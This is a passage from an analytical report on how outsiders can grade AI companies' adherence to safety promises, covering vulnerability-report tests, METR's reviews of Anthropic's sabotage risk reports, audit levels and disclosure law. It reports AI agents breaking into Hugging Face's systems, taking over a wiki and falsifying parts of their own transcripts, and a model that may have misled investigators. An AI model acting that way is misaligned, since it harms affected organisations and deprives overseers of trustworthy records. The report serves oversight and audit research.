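The scores are a weaker measure of whether companies kept their White House promise, because the 20 points did not cover bounties. Companies had promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. Adobe's 6 is therefore evidence of a poor reporting channel but does not prove that it broke the promise. Nor does Google's perfect score prove that it complied. Five months later, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told Transformer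 that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, though he thought the promise was worded so vaguely that such programmes arguably complied.

The choice of standard may also explain part of the gap between companies. The eight entries for companies that signed in July 2023 average 14.6, and the eight for those that signed that September average 7.8. Every company in the first group had also given the British government its own policies, though Google did so through Google DeepMind. The September signatories had not, so the test measured them partly against a standard they had never accepted.

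One person designed the test, sent the messages and awarded the points, so agreement between scorers could not be measured. A second tester could have scored the responses independently and sent additional messages. If a company answers 80% of the reports it receives, a single message has a one in five chance of making it look unresponsive. Three messages, sent by different people in different weeks, would all go unanswered less than 1% of the time. The testers should report real minor flaws where they can, because invented ones waste security staff's time.

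Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. The scores describe early 2024, so they should not count for or against any company now. The test would be cheap to run every year, and companies could not easily prepare for it if the testers did not identify themselves.

### What outsiders can test

The same approach works for any promise that affects what users or the public receive. The companies' letters to the Brennan Center include several such claims. Google wrote that it restricts the election questions Gemini will answer, and Amazon wrote that its watermarks resist tampering.

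| Promise | Outside test | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports of vulnerabilities | Send reports and time the replies | How staff treat reports from other people |
| Mark AI-made images | Generate images, crop and compress them, then look for the mark | Whether versions sold to businesses also add it |
| Limit answers about elections | Ask in several languages and countries | Whether the limits were in place before the last election |
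| Refuse dangerous requests | Try known jailbreaks | How models behave before release |
| Red-team models before release | None that is direct | Whether and when the tests took place |
| Share risk information with governments | None | Everything, unless a recipient confirms it |
| Guard model weights against insiders | None that is lawful | Almost everything |

Outside tests are better at finding failures than at confirming success. One unmarked image is enough to show that a watermarking system has a gap, but a system that fails to mark 3% of images would still pass a hundred independent trials about one time in twenty. For an invisible watermark, the tester also needs a detector, which often only the company can supply.

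When outsiders break a model's safeguards on the day of release, they learn something about the safeguards but little about whether the company tested them, because a company may release a model with flaws it already knows about. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex knowing that testers had beaten one layer of its defences.

Neither company answers nor outside tests can assess insider-threat programmes. The companies told Miller that they were taking extra measures against insiders, but describing those measures in detail would help the people they are meant to stop. An outside tester would have to take a job at the company or bribe an employee, then try to copy the model weights. That would be a crime without the company's permission, and a failed attempt would not show that other people would fail too.

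## Reports by experts with access to the company

Some AI companies have let outside experts read internal documents, question staff and examine records of what their models did. These experts can learn things that no public document or outside test reveals, such as whether a company ran a safety test when it says it did. In return, the company usually has a say in what they examine and publish. Readers also have to take much of the report on trust.

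### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has argued in several reports that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed these reports with access to unpublished evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument about sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from earlier safety assessments. It also shared the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Graders of adherence need this kind of evidence most, because it might let them replace a mark of "trigger undetermined" with a score.

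Private evidence can raise or lower an expert's concerns. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR worried that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. After Anthropic privately shared further results from its scans of those tasks, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor, although it also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model had probably done worse than reported. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

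Even with access to a company, experts can't review evidence it never collected. METR objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on Opus 4.6's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

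Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR had read all five and told readers what kind of information they contained, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for removing them were accurate, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. It found the redactions broadly reasonable but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Readers learn much more from this account than from the redactions alone. But METR did not assess whether the other information Anthropic disclosed privately should have been published. In the 2025 review, it also could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of key assumptions.

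A review can also change the document under review. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. That is good for safety but obscures what the company had produced before the corrections. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions it received on 11 February and 3 March, and recommended the review of the February version. Graders could similarly score the original and record the corrections separately.

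These reviews test Anthropic's argument about risk, not its adherence to its commitments, and each covers only one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and METR says they gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier arrangements had. A single team with access to several companies can at least apply one standard to all of them.

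### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. The terms differed from those of METR's work with Anthropic:

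| | Review of the Opus 4.6 report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evidence | The unredacted report, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Who framed the inquiry | Anthropic wrote the argument that METR assessed | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators |
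| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None, but METR used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |
| Who decided on redactions | Anthropic, with public comments from METR | OpenAI, with agreed wording to mark most gaps |
| What outsiders can check | Anthropic's public report and METR's own measurements of the model | Very little, apart from events that Hugging Face also recorded |

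METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers seven questions about what the models did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had recently proposed that investigators of such incidents examine this, as The Decoder reported. A coder would therefore find little direct evidence in the 91-page report on whether OpenAI had the protections its safety framework required.

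The investigation is more useful for showing how much selected evidence can miss. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing from this set, they drew 100 messages at random from a message board the agents had used and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

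OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple, transparent search. This time METR believes it identified the agent behind 99 of 100 messages. It concludes that these agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, but a sample of 100 with one miss cannot by itself rule out a figure of about 95%. The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts.

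Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Graders who use a language model to read a company's confidential files should choose one from another developer, but the company would first have to let a competitor's model read them.

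OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text indicates it. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. It admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its findings. The admission is to METR's credit, though readers cannot tell which sentences were affected.

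Neither report checks the other. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Without an account from CrowdStrike, a coder should record this engagement as a claim by OpenAI.

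Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, argues that AI companies have no special excuse for restricting access, because outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property. She is right that secrecy and inspection can coexist. But inspectors in those industries generally have legal powers, and much of what they see stays confidential, so the comparison is a better argument for deeper access than for fuller publication.

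In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. They could see records as staff create them, before anyone reconstructs events or chooses which files to share. But they might also grow sympathetic to the people they work beside every day, which is a reason to rotate them. Coders can score the pledge as a commitment, but "embedded" describes only where the evaluators work. To judge their reports, readers would need to know who selects and pays them, which rooms and records they cannot access, and whether the company can stop them from publishing. Although the Hugging Face investigation took place on OpenAI's premises, the questions excluded from it limited it more than distance from the files did.

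### Levels of assurance

The label "independent audit" can describe either three weeks of testing a model or a year of reading internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
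|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, limited documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, samples of logs, staff interviews | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems elsewhere; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
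| AAL-3 | Years; any system, record or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

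AAL-1 is too low for grading adherence. An auditor at that level largely takes the company's statements at face value, so they could confirm that a testing policy exists but not that staff followed it. At AAL-2, an auditor could conclude that the company had reproducible test results and had followed its own release procedure for a particular model, and a coder could use that conclusion to score a promise.

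The levels combine depth and breadth, but an investigation can have one without the other. The Hugging Face investigators read raw transcripts that an AAL-1 auditor would never see, but they examined only one incident, not company-wide practices. A report should therefore state both its level and its scope.

An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead readers because it covers too little. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this problem "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor checks a company's best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. The model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so even a thorough audit of released models would have missed it.

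Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from demand for them. However, the paper proposes protecting auditors' independence through disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment by someone other than the audited company.

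### What the law makes available, and to whom

Laws can require companies to produce evidence whether or not they want to be graded, but much of it goes only to officials.

| Rule and status | What public graders can see | What stays with officials or the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models |
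| The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, with powers of enforcement since August 2026 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where publication helps to manage the risk | Full frameworks and model reports, incident reports, and answers to the AI Office |
| The White House accord of September 2026, voluntary | Whether a company has hired an auditor, if it announces this | The auditor's findings, which go to a committee of the company's board |

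SB 53 is the most useful of these to a public grader. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It may withhold trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Graders therefore have more reason to trust a company's answers to their questions than they did before 2026.

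The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers to investigate. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company that supplies incomplete or misleading information. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Officials have to protect trade secrets in the material they collect, so graders cannot expect to read it.

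Little information about an incident may reach the public, as a case from September 2026 shows. After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report but would not say when. According to Fortune (2026), the legal deadline is 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The Commission can therefore check whether OpenAI reported on time, but a public grader cannot. Legislators are not guaranteed answers either. Fortune also reports that two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI refused to answer.

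Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The audits could give graders regular evidence about conduct, but only if auditors examine what companies did as well as what they wrote, and enough of the findings become public. Until then, graders who want evidence from inside an American company mostly have to negotiate for it.

### Coding evidence that the public cannot see

A grader could ask a company to let coders read its confidential files without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues describe arrangements that would help, some of them borrowed from company mergers, where "clean teams" read sensitive records but take no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Combined with double coding, the procedure could run as follows:

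1. The grader publishes the codebook and the types of record it will request, and signs a contract with the company.
2. The company lists every model it has released or used widely inside the company. The grader chooses a random sample from the list.
3. A specialist reads the records on the premises and writes a confidential expert report, without proposing scores.
4. Two coders whom the company has cleared to read the files score each item separately. Before comparing answers, each lodges a hash of their score sheet outside the company, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
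5. A third cleared coder decides the items on which the two disagree.
6. The company checks the draft for factual errors and secrets, but has no say over the scores.

The public would see the scores, the rules, the agreement figures and a summary of each type of source. Suppose a company had promised to test every advanced model for cyber risks before its staff used the model widely. The published entry might look like this:

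| Part of the entry | Published content |
|---|---|
| Rule for "kept" | Every sampled model has a dated test record from before wide internal use |
| Original scores | Partly kept; not kept |
| Adjudicator's decision | Partly kept, because eight of ten models met the rule |
| Records made at the time | Ten release checklists, eight test logs |
| Evidence produced for the graders | Three staff interviews, one written statement |
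| Resting on the company's word alone | The date when wide use began for two models |
| Withheld | Contents of the tests, names of unreleased models |

The entry separates records made at the time from evidence produced for the graders, because a test log from March is harder to tailor to the codebook than a memo written after the coders arrived. The grader should also report agreement separately for public and confidential items. If the coders agreed on 90% of public items but only 60% of confidential ones, readers would know that the confidential evidence was harder to interpret.

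Some scores are themselves sensitive. Publishing a score of "not kept" for the security of model weights would show thieves that a weakness exists. The grader could withhold such a score for a fixed period, say 90 days, while the company repairs the weakness, and announce immediately that it is withholding a score. Without a fixed limit, the company could keep a bad score secret by never finishing the repair.

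**The company selects the files.** OpenAI's first transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity, which could have happened without bad faith. Random sampling from a company's list of models helps if the list is complete. If the company failed to test four of the 40 models on its list, a sample of ten would include at least one of the four 70% of the time, and a sample of 20 would include one 95% of the time. But sampling cannot find a model that the company left off the list. To catch an omission, graders would have to compare the list with another source, such as records of computing use, security logs or interviews with staff who did not prepare it. Brundage and colleagues reserve full accounting of computing use for their higher levels, so a small grading project would probably have to rely on partial checks.

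The company might also refuse to hand over a sampled file. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is reasonable here, though it would be too harsh for a company that merely declined to publish its security measures. Cleared coders can read a file without revealing it, so a company that has agreed to the procedure can seldom cite secrecy as a reason to refuse. The grader should score the missing item as not kept and give the refusal as the reason. A company that never agreed to the procedure would stay at "insufficient evidence".

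**Outsiders cannot replicate the scores.** This is true, and no summary of sources fully solves it. A reader could recalculate the agreement rate from the original scores but could not tell whether both coders had misread the same log. A second cleared team could score a random fifth of the items without seeing the first team's answers, and the grader could publish how often the two teams matched. The original coders could also score some promises from public evidence alone. If outsiders scored those items and got the same results, they would have some reason to trust the coders' work on the confidential items, but no added reason to trust the files themselves.

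The files should also be preserved. The company could keep a sealed copy for five years, the period California already sets for redacted material, and the grader could keep a hash of each file. A court or regulator could then check whether the documents it obtained were the ones the coders had read. Replication by the company also has some value, particularly when the result goes against its interests. OpenAI's own test confirmed METR's suspicion that most of the relevant activity was missing from the first transcripts.

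**The company can withdraw access after a bad grade.** Graders who fear this may soften their scores without being asked, and METR's account of its own judgement calls suggests this pressure is real. A three-year contract is better than an invitation renewed after each report, because one bad grade would not end the work. The contract should also let the grader announce any withdrawal and keep earlier scores public. Limits on redaction matter just as much. Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information, and a score based on confidential files arguably qualifies. A grading contract would have to explicitly exempt the scores, the rules and the agreement figures from redaction.

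Companies can refuse to sign an access contract or to renew it. The average grade of those that take part would probably make the industry look better than it is, as survey answers do, so the grader should list every company it approached, including those that refused. Only a legal duty to admit auditors would take this choice away from companies, and the coders would still need the right to publish what they found.
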